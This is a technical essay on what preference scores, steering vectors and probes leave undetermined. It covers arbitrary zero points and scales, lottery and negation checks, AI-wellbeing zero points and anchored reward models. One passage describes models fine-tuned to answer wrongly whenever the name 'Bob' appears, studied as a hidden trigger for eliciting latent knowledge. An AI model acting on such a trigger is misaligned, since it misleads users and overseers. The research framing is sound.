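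Let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes per small change in each activation entry. If J·v₀ = 0, steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v, to a linear approximation. Adding a direction to a probe leaves its classifications unchanged if the activations don't vary along that direction and the threshold is adjusted for any constant shift in the scores. These directions need not be the same as those with J·v₀ = 0.

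The equivalent steering vectors in the example all raise the sum by 1, so they have the same component along (1, 1). Choosing the shortest of them, (0.5, 0.5), is another case of gauge fixing.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to claim that steering vectors are fundamentally non-identifiable. They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with vectors for formality, politeness and humor. Each vector v was the average difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They then added a random vector v⊥ perpendicular to v and compared the texts produced with v and with v + v⊥ on 100 new prompts, with 10 samples each. They scored each text from 0 to 1 using a rule based on typical words and style. The table shows their results with ten random vectors per trait. Cohen's d is the difference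 between two averages in units of the standard deviation, and they treat values below 0.2 as negligible.

| Model and trait | Cohen's d, v against v + v⊥ | Correlation of scores | Score with v⊥ alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
| Qwen, politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen, humor | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama, formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
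| Llama, politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama, humor | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

The last column undermines their conclusion. If the later layers ignored v⊥, steering with v⊥ alone would produce the same text as no steering, yet v⊥ scored as high as v. The simplest explanation is that neither vector did much, and both sets of texts scored about what unsteered text would. The ratio of the two scores can't be used to detect this, because a score of 0 doesn't mean that steering had no effect. The relevant comparison is each vector's gain over the unsteered model.

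Their test on logits (the model's raw scores for each possible next word) has a similar weakness. The logits under v and v + v⊥ were 0.49 to 0.90 times as far apart as those under v and a random vector of the same length. Geometry alone could produce a ratio below 1, which they take as evidence of equivalence. With v⊥ as long as v, the distance between v and v + v⊥ equals the length of v. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the distance between v and a random vector of the same length is about √2 times as large. A network equally sensitive to every direction would therefore give a ratio of about 1/√2, or 0.71. The three ratios for Qwen were above 0.71 and the three for Llama were below it.

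The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the vectors' strength. If outputs respond linearly and the shifts from different vectors are unrelated, a ratio of R means that v moved the logits √(1/R² − 1) times as far as a random vector did, or about 0.5 times for humor in Qwen and 1.8 times for formality in Llama. By this measure, the steering vectors were hardly stronger than random ones.

Other results fit poorly with equivalence. Venkatesh and Kurapath expected a high correlation between the scores under v and v + v⊥ but didn't find one, although sampling noise may explain this. When they repeated the test with prompts on other topics, in other genres and about safety, the 24 values of d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63, all above their threshold of 0.2.

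Their proof also holds only if there is a vector that the later layers ignore for every prompt, because the Jacobian depends on the prompt. Nothing guarantees that such a vector exists. A model with 50,000 possible next words and 4,000 activation entries has enough outputs to respond to every direction. Many directions probably have very small effects, but that is a weaker claim than that some have none. A second argument in the paper changes the activations and the next layer's weights together, as in the earlier example of doubling a hidden state and halving the weights. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't make two vectors equivalent in a model whose weights stay fixed.

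A random orthogonal vector v⊥ with little effect is no evidence that v is unimportant. If v raised formality by 10 points and v⊥ had no effect, v + v⊥ would also raise it by 10, and the whole effect would still come from v. Equal scores also don't show that two vectors are both good. Suppose formality depends on one direction r, and two steering vectors of length 1 have a cosine of −0.54. Their sum has length 0.96, so if they push equally far along r, neither can push further than 0.48, less than half of what the best vector of length 1 achieves. If one of the two were a principal component, the line along which the data vary most, its sign would be arbitrary, and so would the sign of the cosine. Reversing that vector would raise the limit to 0.88.

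A better test would start with a vector that has a large effect, add a long component that has no effect by itself, and check that the large effect remains.

### Probes trained on a model's choices

A probe can also learn from scores instead of labels, and then it inherits whatever the scores leave undetermined. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, showed Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one the model chose to complete. From choices among 6,000 tasks they fitted a utility μ for each task. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report of this work, gives the formula as

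P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ(A) − μ(B)).

They then used ridge regression to predict μ from the activations at the end of each task's prompt.

Adding 5 to every utility doesn't change the choice probabilities. The regression then adds 5 to b and leaves w unchanged. More generally, replacing μ with c·μ + k replaces w with c·w and b with c·b + k, because the ridge solution is linear in its targets. A positive probe score therefore doesn't mean that the model likes a task in any absolute sense, since the task could be the least bad one in a pool of bad tasks.

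This formula leaves only the zero point of the utilities undetermined, because Φ fixes the size of the noise. The unit is the randomness in the model's choices, so a persona that chooses more consistently gets larger utilities, as careful annotators do. Gilg and colleagues accordingly treat utilities as determined only up to an affine transformation. Before comparing the preferences of different personas, such as an evil character or a slacker, they give each persona's utilities the same mean and spread. This removes any difference in how much the personas like tasks overall.

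The probe's predictions correlated with utilities on new tasks at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Correlation doesn't depend on scale or shift, so these results concern the probe's direction and sign. Another test used differences between scores, which don't depend on where zero is set. Gemma's probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 points lower than matched benign ones under the default assistant persona, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, trained on the same utilities, showed no such reversal, so the wording of the conversation alone doesn't easily explain the reversal in Gemma.

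These results show that activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to choose. To test whether it does, Gilg and colleagues steered the model by adding the probe direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracting it from the other's. In Gemma, the chance of choosing the steered task rose from about 1% to 99% as the steering strength went from −6% to +6% of the average activation length. A random direction of the same length had no effect. They chose that range after seeing results, but an effect this large doesn't depend on the exact endpoint. The earlier report found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, on pairs of tasks where the model was already undecided.

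This is much stronger evidence about direction than a high correlation. It also settles the sign, since pushing one way makes the model choose a task and pushing the other way makes the model avoid it. But an average effect can hide exceptions. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that vectors from seven types of prompt all worked on average but often moved individual examples the wrong way.

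A probe can be accurate even when steering along its direction has little effect on the model's choices. Qwen's probe was slightly more accurate than Gemma's, but steering changed Qwen's choices by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 for Gemma. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and steering up to 40 times more strongly didn't help.

The direction isn't unique either, even in Gemma. After removing it from the activations, Gilg and colleagues could train a new probe that predicted utilities almost as well on familiar topics, though much worse on unfamiliar ones. Probes for different personas had an average cosine of only 0.09, yet each predicted the other personas' utilities to some extent. Although adding the direction is enough to change a choice, removing it while the model was choosing left 98% to 99% of choices the same, so the model doesn't need it to choose.

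Steering provides less information about the unit. If utility were additive, raising A's utility would change the choice exactly as much as lowering B's by the same amount. For pairs of benign tasks in Gemma, a strong enough push against one task controlled the choice completely, while a push in favor of one gave only a small boost. Gilg and colleagues suggest this is because the model already values most benign tasks highly. Whatever the reason, a push of 1% of activation length doesn't correspond to a fixed change in utility.

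Steering one task up and the other down does not determine the zero point, because it affects only the difference between them. Unsteered behavior is a reference point, but not a neutral one, since the unsteered model already favors some tasks. Refusals come closer to setting a zero because they reflect a choice between a task and doing nothing, but the main result counts only the trials in which the model chose a task.

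## What internal consistency checks can and cannot fix

Consistency checks are easy to run because they need no outside labels. A researcher collects several scores that should have a known relation to each other and measures how far they depart from it. A check can remove an ambiguity only if its value changes under the corresponding transformation, so each check misses some ambiguities that you can work out in advance.

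| Check | What it requires | Changes to the scores that it detects | Changes that it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | If A outscores B and B outscores C, then A outscores C | none | all |
| Adding differences | The gaps from A to B and from B to C sum to the gap from A to C | none | all |
| Gambles | A gamble's score is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores | curved distortions, such as squaring | c·u + b for any c and b |
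| Bundles | The score of two items together is the sum of their scores | shifts | c·u for any c |
| Negation | The probabilities of a statement and its negation sum to 1 | a shift of the log-odds | reversing every answer, and much else |

### Transitivity and differences

A reward model can't fail the first two checks, transitivity and additivity, because it gives each response one score. Rankings by score are always transitive, and differences between scores always add up. Reversing the sign of every score, or replacing the scores with random numbers, would not produce any violations.

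Internal consistency checks test only the choices used to build a score. They can reveal a cycle, in which A is chosen over B, B over C and C over A. If the choices are complete and contain no cycle, some scoring function reproduces them, but so does any increasing transformation of it.

Checking whether score differences add up is a stricter test of choices. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they should prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they preferred A to C only 60% of the time, no set of single scores for the three responses could fit all three rates. Xing tested Chatbot Arena votes for failures of this kind, as described earlier.

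The expected rate also depends slightly on the assumed shape of the noise. If A beats B and B beats C 76% of the time each, A should beat C 90.9% of the time under logistic noise and 92.1% under Gaussian noise with equal variances. Telling these apart with any confidence would take more than 2,000 comparisons of A with C.

### Gambles

Choices between gambles carry information that choices between guaranteed outcomes don't. The expected utility property requires the utility of a gamble, or lottery, to equal the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If outcomes X, Y and Z have utilities 0, 0.5 and 1, a gamble that gives X or Z with equal probability has utility 0.5, the same as Y. The table shows the effect of transforming all four scores.

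| Transformation | X | Y | Z | Gamble | Average of X and Z | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| u² | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3u + 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 |
| −u | 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

Squaring the scores preserves their order, so it passes every ranking test, but it fails this check. The affine change 3u + 2 and the sign reversal both pass. Only the direction of the choices can rule out the sign reversal in the last row.

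More generally, a transformation f passes every gamble if f(p·u + (1 − p)·v) = p·f(u) + (1 − p)·f(v) for all utilities u and v and all probabilities p, and only functions of the form c·u + b satisfy this. Testing a single gamble is a much weaker check. For example, u + 0.1·sin(2πu) leaves 0, 0.5 and 1 unchanged and passes the test in the table, but it moves a utility of 0.25 to 0.35.

The check also weakens if a developer uses it as a training penalty. A network with the squared scores 0, 0.25 and 1 can remove the violation by raising the gamble's score from 0.25 to 0.5, without correcting the distorted outcome scores. The gamble then wrongly scores higher than Y, but only a comparison between the two would reveal the error. So the penalty rules out curved distortions only if the training data include choices that involve gambles.

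The Gaussian reward model has a second problem. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number leaves the comparison loss unchanged, but multiplying by 0.1 cuts the squared violation in the table from 0.0625 to 0.000625. Training could therefore keep lowering the penalty by shrinking the scale, without making the scores any more coherent. Dividing the violation by the spread of the utilities would prevent this.

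### Lottery tests on language models

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) fits scores to a language model's own choices and tests whether those choices behave like those of an agent with a utility function. The researchers wrote 500 short outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question ten times with the outcomes in each order, and fitted a Gaussian model with a mean and a standard deviation for each outcome. By default, the method samples about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

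The choices became more coherent as models became more capable. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. GPT-4o's fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of its choices on pairs left out of the fit. When Mazeika and colleagues ran the same procedure on random answers, the figure was 50.3%. This control matters because a utility model with two free parameters per outcome might have fitted anything.

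The lottery test compared each lottery's utility, estimated from the model's choices, with the average utility of its outcomes. The mean absolute error was lower for models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −0.87). The same trend appeared for implicit lotteries, such as the result of an upcoming election, where the question doesn't state the probabilities.

Agreement between the Gaussian fit and the lottery test is better evidence for an interval scale than either method alone, because they estimate the gaps between utilities differently. The Gaussian fit uses how often the model's choices vary, while the lottery test uses trade-offs between sure things and risks. Suppose outcomes X, Y and Z have true utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, but the assumed shape of the noise is wrong and the fit returns 0, 0.25 and 1. If the model is indifferent between Y and an even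 gamble between X and Z, both would get a fitted utility of 0.25. The average of X and Z would still be 0.5, so the lottery test would show an error of 0.25. The small errors in large models suggest that this kind of distortion is modest.

Part of the result may have simpler explanations. A small model whose choices are mostly noise will have a large lottery error whether or not it has any attitude to risk. A large model might score "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" halfway between the two amounts by blending the phrases, without using the probabilities. Changing a 90–10 gamble to a 10–90 one would test this, because the words stay the same while the correct utility changes a lot. Implicit lotteries make blending less likely, but their expected utility depends on the probability the model gives each outcome, which is unknown.

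Mazeika and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's mean and variance from the model's activations. Accuracy was near chance for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and approached that of the direct fit for one with 70 billion. Because the probes are trained on the same choices as the direct fit, their zero point is also arbitrary.

Consistency checks also cannot determine which wording of a question elicits a model's real values. The original question presents the options as observations about the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. A critic argued that GPT-4o mini was treating the options as news, and reworded the questions to make clear that the model was choosing whether particular people would be saved. Under the new wording, the model's utility for cash fell relative to its utility for lives. A model can be coherent under each wording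 and still have a different utility function under each.

### A zero for AI wellbeing

Affine changes pass the lottery test, so the test can't determine a zero point. In a later paper, *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), who include several of the same researchers, report "a zero point" that separates experiences that are good for a model from those that are bad for it. They measure what they call functional wellbeing and leave open whether any of it is conscious.

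In his critical review *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), the philosopher Iwan Williams describes the main measurement. The researchers put two transcripts into a model's context, formatted as conversations it had taken part in, and asked which had made it "more happy / less sad". They did this for 56 models in all, using images and audio as well as text, and fitted the same kind of Gaussian model as before.

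Asking a model which of two conversations left it happier can't show where zero is. A model that enjoyed both conversations and a model that hated both could give the same answer, since the second would pick the one that left it "less sad". But the reported results depend on the zero. *AI Wellbeing*, the Center for AI Safety's project page, lists eight kinds of interaction above zero, from positive personal reflection at +2.30 to legal and compliance tasks at +0.13. Ten are below it, from nonsensical input at −0.04 to attempted jailbreaks at −1.63. Raising every score by 0.4 would move five of the ten negative kinds, including tedious tasks, above zero without changing the model's choice between any two of them. The page also ranks commercial models by the share of their experiences that are not confidently negative, and that ranking could change if one model's zero moved and another's didn't.

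The zero point therefore has to come from something other than choices between single experiences. Choices between bundles can determine it if the value of two experiences together is the sum of their separate values. Ren and colleagues also compared bundles of options, which Williams reads as evidence that the utilities have meaningful gap sizes and not just an order.

Suppose that every fitted score is the true value plus an unknown constant k. A bundle of A and B contains k once, but the sum of their separate scores contains it twice, so

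k = r(A) + r(B) − r(A and B).

If A scores 3.0, B scores 2.5 and the bundle scores 3.5, then the offset k is 2.0, and an experience scoring 2.0 is neutral. An experience C that scores 1.2 is bad despite its positive score, and adding it to A should lower the score from 3.0 to 2.2. The method needs comparisons between bundles of different sizes. If every option is a pair, adding a constant to each experience shifts every option's score equally, so no choice changes.

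A consistency check helps here because different bundles must give the same k. In the example, A and C give 3.0 + 1.2 − 2.2 = 2.0 again. If the model instead averaged the experiences in a bundle, A and B would give a neutral point of 2.75 while A and C would give 2.1, and the mismatch would show that the zero was an artifact.

Whether experiences add up is a substantive question. Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, argues that adding wellbeing makes sense only if there is a natural way of combining its bearers that satisfies the axioms of extensive measurement, as laying rods end to end does for length. Combining conversations may not qualify. *LLM retrospective preferences can diverge from turn by turn* used 18 transcripts in which nine turns of scolding, in one of three wordings, led to one of six endings, such as an apology or more scolding. The model rated its state from 1 to 7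 after each turn and also judged whole conversations in retrospect. The paper reports that the two measures can diverge. A similar gap between momentary and remembered experience is well known in people. If a model's judgment of a conversation isn't the sum of its parts, a zero obtained by adding conversations together is suspect too.

Even perfect additivity would not settle what the zero point means. If each extra conversation lowered a bundle's score by a fixed 0.3, perhaps because of the added text, the bundle scores would still add up exactly, but the neutral point would be 0.3 higher. The zero would then mark an experience just pleasant enough to make up for its length, rather than one that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant.

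The study contains two other possible sources of a zero. Ren and colleagues asked models to rate how happy an experience had made them from 1 to 7, with 4 labeled "neither happy nor unhappy". This zero comes from the meaning of the label, so it is an anchor and not a consistency check. They also gave models a tool for ending the conversation. A model that uses it at least treats stopping as better than continuing, so this zero is the value of stopping, whatever that value is.

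These sources could place the zero at different scores, and the reported agreement between measures doesn't test whether they do. The average correlation between the ratings and the fitted utilities was 0.47 across 42 models, and it was higher in more capable models. If every rating rose by one point, every 3 would become a 4 and the correlation would still be 0.47. Models also tended to end conversations with low fitted utility, but that would still be true if every utility shifted by the same amount. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) proposes accepting a welfare attribution only if several measures converge. To support a claim about the zero, "converge" would need a stricter meaning, for example that models give a rating of 4 to the experiences that the bundles place at zero.

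A zero would also not make every comparison of amounts meaningful. *Better than nothing on defining the valence of a life* gives the example of the Celsius scale, which has a defined zero but isn't a ratio scale. An experience with a wellbeing score of +2.30 is twice as good as one with a score of +1.15 only if two of the lesser experiences match one of the greater in some sense. Additive bundles would provide that sense, but a neutral rating or a stop button would not.

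Ren and colleagues also trained probes on the last-token hidden states of twelve open-weight models, with one linear output for the mean of an experience's utility and another for its standard deviation. The probes predicted the models' choices with 82.9% accuracy, compared with 84.6% for the Gaussian model fitted directly to the choices. The researchers conclude that experienced utility is "not merely an artifact of output text".

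The result shows that the information is present in the activations before the model is asked to compare. It doesn't determine the zero point, since adding 5 to every mean the probe predicts leaves every predicted choice the same. It also doesn't show that the model uses the information, because, as Williams notes, Ren and colleagues didn't steer along the probe direction. Gilg and colleagues did change one model's choices by steering, but they studied which task a model picks next.

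Williams accepts that the states are graded and respond systematically to what happens in a conversation. The dispute is over whether they are states of pleasure and displeasure. They could instead be preferences, judgments about which requests are appropriate, or part of portraying a character. For example, a model trained to recognize harmful requests might end such conversations and report that they made it sad. The two measures would then agree even if the model felt no displeasure. Williams also notes that nobody gave the models a way to prolong a good experience, so the positive half of the scale has been tested less than the negative half.

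*AI Welfare Is Bullshit* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) objects that training shapes both the models and the indicators people use to assess them. Fine-tuning can increase or decrease expressions of distress, and no outside event, comparable to a safety failure, would show an indicator to be wrong. The objection is too strong for preference measurements, which do predict choices held out of the fit. It applies with more force to the zero point, because nobody has named an observation that would show it to be wrong.

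### Statements and their negations

For probes that read truth, the natural check is negation, because a statement and its negation can't both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built an entire training method on this idea. Contrast-consistent search turns each yes–no question into two statements, one ending in "Yes" and the other in "No", and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true. The loss for one question is

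(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1. A probe that answers 50% to everything would satisfy it, so the second term is small only when one of the two probabilities is near 0. Neither term uses labels.

Reversing a probe replaces each probability p with 1 − p, so that it labels true statements false and vice versa. The table gives the loss before and after the reversal.

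| p⁺ | p⁻ | Loss | Loss after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two losses are equal whenever the probabilities sum to 1, as they do in the first two rows. If p⁻ = 1 − p⁺, the first term is zero for both probes, and the second is the square of the smaller of p⁺ and 1 − p⁺, which stays the same when the probe is reversed. A perfectly consistent truth detector therefore has the same loss as the falsehood detector made by reversing it.

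The loss is not the same everywhere, however, as the other rows show. Subtracting the loss after reversal from the loss before it gives

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1) · (1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|).

The loss is higher for a probe that tends to call both statements true than for its reversed copy, which tends to call both false. This asymmetry does not help find the sign, because the loss stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ trade places. It depends on how far the pair is from consistency, not on which statement the probe favors. Reversal leaves the loss unchanged only for consistent probes, but training pushes probes toward consistency.

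Burns and colleagues acknowledged the sign problem and reported the accuracy of whichever sign did better. With the sign chosen this way, contrast-consistent search beat the models' own answers by an average of 4 percentage points across six models and ten question-answering datasets. They also suggested using conjunctions to find the sign without labels. If two unrelated statements are each true half the time, both are true a quarter of the time, so a truth probe should accept about 25% of such conjunctions and its reversed copy about 75%. Because reversing the probe changes the result, this check can identify the sign. But it depends on knowing which word means "and". If the word actually meant "or", the truth probe would accept about 75%, and the check would select the reversed probe.

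The more serious problem is that a probe can treat a statement and its negation consistently without tracking truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can reach zero loss. Let h be any yes–no property of a question, coded as 1 or 0, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the two probabilities sum to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. A thousand questions have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and each set has a probe with zero loss. Reversing one of these probes only produces another probe in the same family.

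One reply is that the theorem allows any function as a probe, while contrast-consistent search uses only linear ones. This restriction helps only if there are far more questions than activation entries, since with fewer questions than entries a linear probe can fit nearly any set of answers. A better reply is that the result in practice depends on which zero-loss probe training finds, and truth might be an easy feature to find.

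Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unsupervised probes would pick up a feature other than the intended one. They took movie reviews, whose sentiment the probes were supposed to detect, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unsupervised probes learned to distinguish the two added words. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tended to predict her opinion. Probes trained on labels still detected the sentiment, so the activations contained it, but the unsupervised methods had found whatever feature was most prominent.

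Emmons found in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* (2023) that using the main axis of variation in the differences between paired activations, with no consistency loss, was nearly as accurate as that method. Most of the accuracy came from pairing the statements, which cancels everything they share and makes the difference between "Yes" and "No" prominent.

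*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) addresses this problem by sorting the activation pairs into clusters, so that prompts containing "banana" and prompts containing "shed" fall into different ones, and normalizing each cluster separately. This removes the distracting difference, and the probes became much better at finding the intended feature. The paper acknowledges that the method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what a character it is simulating would believe.

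Further logical checks would not distinguish the truth from Alice's opinions either. If Alice is a sensible person, her opinions respect negation and conjunction as well as the facts do, so a probe that reads them would pass any test based on logic alone. The only way to catch it is to look at questions Alice gets wrong, which requires knowing the right answers. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied a case of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, which uses labels to settle what the pairs alone leave open, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts.

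### Coherence and the choice of objective

Alice's opinions are one case of a general limit on consistency checks. A representation theorem shows that if an agent's choices satisfy certain axioms, then some utility function describes them. The best known is von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem about lotteries. Training a model with penalties for violating these axioms can make it more coherent, but coherence does not determine the model's objective (Andrews, 2026), so a coherent model can still have the wrong goals.

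This is because the converse of the theorem also holds. If you assign any utilities to a set of outcomes and rank all lotteries by expected utility, the resulting choices satisfy every axiom. An agent that values X, Y and Z at 0, 0.5 and 1 has a penalty of zero, and so does one that values them at 1, 0.5 and 0, even though its preferences are all reversed. Adding the penalty to a loss can therefore change which objective is selected only by ruling out incoherent ones.

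With 500 outcomes, as in the experiments of Mazeika and colleagues, a utility function has 500 values. Choosing a zero and a unit by convention fixes two of them, and the axioms don't restrict the other 498. Someone has to supply those by making choices, for example by stating, for each remaining outcome, what probability of getting the best outcome rather than the worst would make a gamble between the two just as good.

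## External anchors: fixing the zero and the unit with reference labels

The Celsius scale takes its zero from the freezing point of water and its unit from the gap between freezing and boiling. Judgments that one object is hotter than another could not have fixed either, however many were collected. Reward scores also need outside facts to fix their scale, and how many depends on the number of constants the comparisons leave undetermined.

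The Bradley–Terry formula leaves one constant free for each prompt, the shift b(x), so one response of known value fixes it. The Gaussian reward model also leaves a scale c(x) free, so it needs two responses of known value. Suppose the Gaussian model gives mean rewards of 10, 20 and 40 to three responses to a prompt, and we know from elsewhere that the first is worth 1. Dividing by 10 gives 1, 2 and 4, and subtracting 9 gives 1, 11 and 31, so both match the known value. If we also know that the second response is worth 2, only the division fits.

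A reference can serve as an anchor only if someone knows its value. The reference centering that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested subtracts the average score of twelve generated responses whose quality nobody had measured, so it fixes the gauge but does not anchor the scores.

### Two thresholds for each response

Annotators can rarely tell you that a response is worth exactly 1, but they can tell you whether it is acceptable and whether it is excellent. Fang and colleagues use two yes-or-no labels of this kind, which record whether a response's value exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. In the Gaussian model, the shares of labels above the two thresholds are

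q₁ = Φ((r − τ₁)/s) and q₂ = Φ((r − τ₂)/s).

Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers that Φ turns into q₁ and q₂. Then

r − τ₁ = s·z₁ and r − τ₂ = s·z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r and leaves τ₂ − τ₁ = s·(z₁ − z₂), so

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Here are two responses, with thresholds at 0 and 1.

| Response | Labels above 0 | Labels above 1 | z₁ | z₂ | s | r |
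|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 69% | 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

A and B are equally good on average, but opinions of B vary twice as much. Although comparing A with B would give an even split, a third response with r = 0 and s = 1 would lose to A 76% of the time and to B 67% of the time.

The formula for s divides by z₁ − z₂, so errors matter most when that difference is small. If 100 people label each response, the standard error of s is about 0.15 for A and 0.42 for B. Fang and colleagues note that thresholds carry little information if they are too close together or too extreme. With thresholds at 0 and 0.1, for example, 84.1% of labels for A would exceed the first and 81.6% would exceed the second. Overstating the second share by one percentage point would raise the estimate of s from 1 to about 1.6. With thresholds at 0 and 1, the same error would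 raise it only to 1.03. A threshold at −3 would be almost useless for A, because 99.997% of labels would exceed it.

### What the comparisons still add

The derivation uses no comparisons. Unlimited anchor labels on every response are enough to identify r and s, so comparisons only make the estimates more precise.

Comparisons matter more when only some responses have anchor labels. Measuring both shares for one response fixes c(x) and b(x) for its prompt, since its s sets the scale and its r then sets the shift. Comparisons can then determine the unknowns for the other responses, provided the prompt has at least four responses in total, so that there are at least as many pairs as remaining unknowns.

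Comparisons can also expose some faults in the anchors. The table shows the formula's estimates for a response with r = 0.5 and s = 1 if people use the thresholds in unexpected ways. The two thresholds create three categories: below both, between them, and above both.

| How people label the response | Above 0 | Above 1 | Inferred r | Inferred s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model assumes | 69% | 31% | 0.5 | 1 |
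| Their standards are 0.5 higher | 50% | 16% | 0 | 1 |
| They put the upper threshold at 2 for this prompt | 69% | 7% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Half of those who would pick an extreme category pick the middle | 85% | 15% | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| A single judge always picks the middle | 100% | 0% | between 0 and 1 | 0 |

The proof that two thresholds are enough assumes that each threshold means the same thing for every prompt. If people demand more of medical advice than of jokes, medical answers get lower values of r, so r again contains a free shift b(x). If people also space the thresholds differently for different prompts, r again contains a free scale c(x) too. Comparisons within a prompt can't reveal either problem, because they don't depend on b(x) or c(x).

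Comparisons can reveal that people avoid extreme categories, because that distortion isn't a shift or a change of scale. Suppose people avoid extremes in the same way for a response with r = 0 and s = 1. The inferred values then predict that this response loses to the one in the table 60% of the time, when the true figure is 64%. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take more than a thousand comparisons of that one pair.

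### Labels cut from another model's scores

Preference datasets seldom include labels for whether a response is acceptable or excellent, so Fang and colleagues generated them automatically. They used scores from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and from two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The language models rated each response from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and clarity, and a weighted sum of the ratings gave one score per response. The two thresholds were the 25th and 75th percentiles of each source's centered scores.

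The unit of r then depends on the source. If the two percentiles are −4 and 4 for one source and −0.5 and 0.5 for another, the same three categories produce values of r and s that are eight times larger for the first source. A source trained only on comparisons also has an arbitrary shift for each prompt. If a prompt has a low shift, the scores of good responses to it could fall below both thresholds, and the new model would learn that those responses are bad.

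The reference labels also cause a problem with what s measures. Each source gives a response one fixed score, as in the last row of the table, so the labels, taken literally, imply that s is zero. A trained network won't reach zero, because it can't predict every label from the text, but the s it learns from these labels reflects its own uncertainty about the source's score. Human disagreement affects s only through the split votes in the comparisons.

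In a simulation, Fang and colleagues did test labels that fit their theory. They drew each response's value at random from its true distribution and labeled it by where it fell relative to the two thresholds. The model with anchors recovered both r and s, and it outperformed the plain Gaussian model even after they corrupted 40% of the anchor labels. This supports the mathematics, but it doesn't show that a model can learn how much people disagree from a judge with fixed opinions.

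### Results on real preference data

The main experiments used four datasets with several votes on each pair. The votes came from people in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and from ten reward models in PersonalLLM. Fang and colleagues discarded pairs with evenly split votes, where disagreement is greatest. They compared the anchored models with Bradley–Terry models trained on soft or majority labels and with a plain Gaussian model.

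The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a model must score the better of two responses higher. The first four rows are for reward models with 1 billion parameters and the last two for models with 8 billion.

| Training data | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Gaussian | Anchored, Skywork | Anchored, DeepSeek Pro | Anchored, DeepSeek Flash |
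|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref (1B) | 44.7% | 58.6% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 (1B) | 72.2% | 73.5% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 (1B) | 69.1% | 64.8% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM (1B) | 71.3% | 68.6% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |
| MultiPref (8B) | 72.6% | 69.0% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 (8B) | 87.1% | 85.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |

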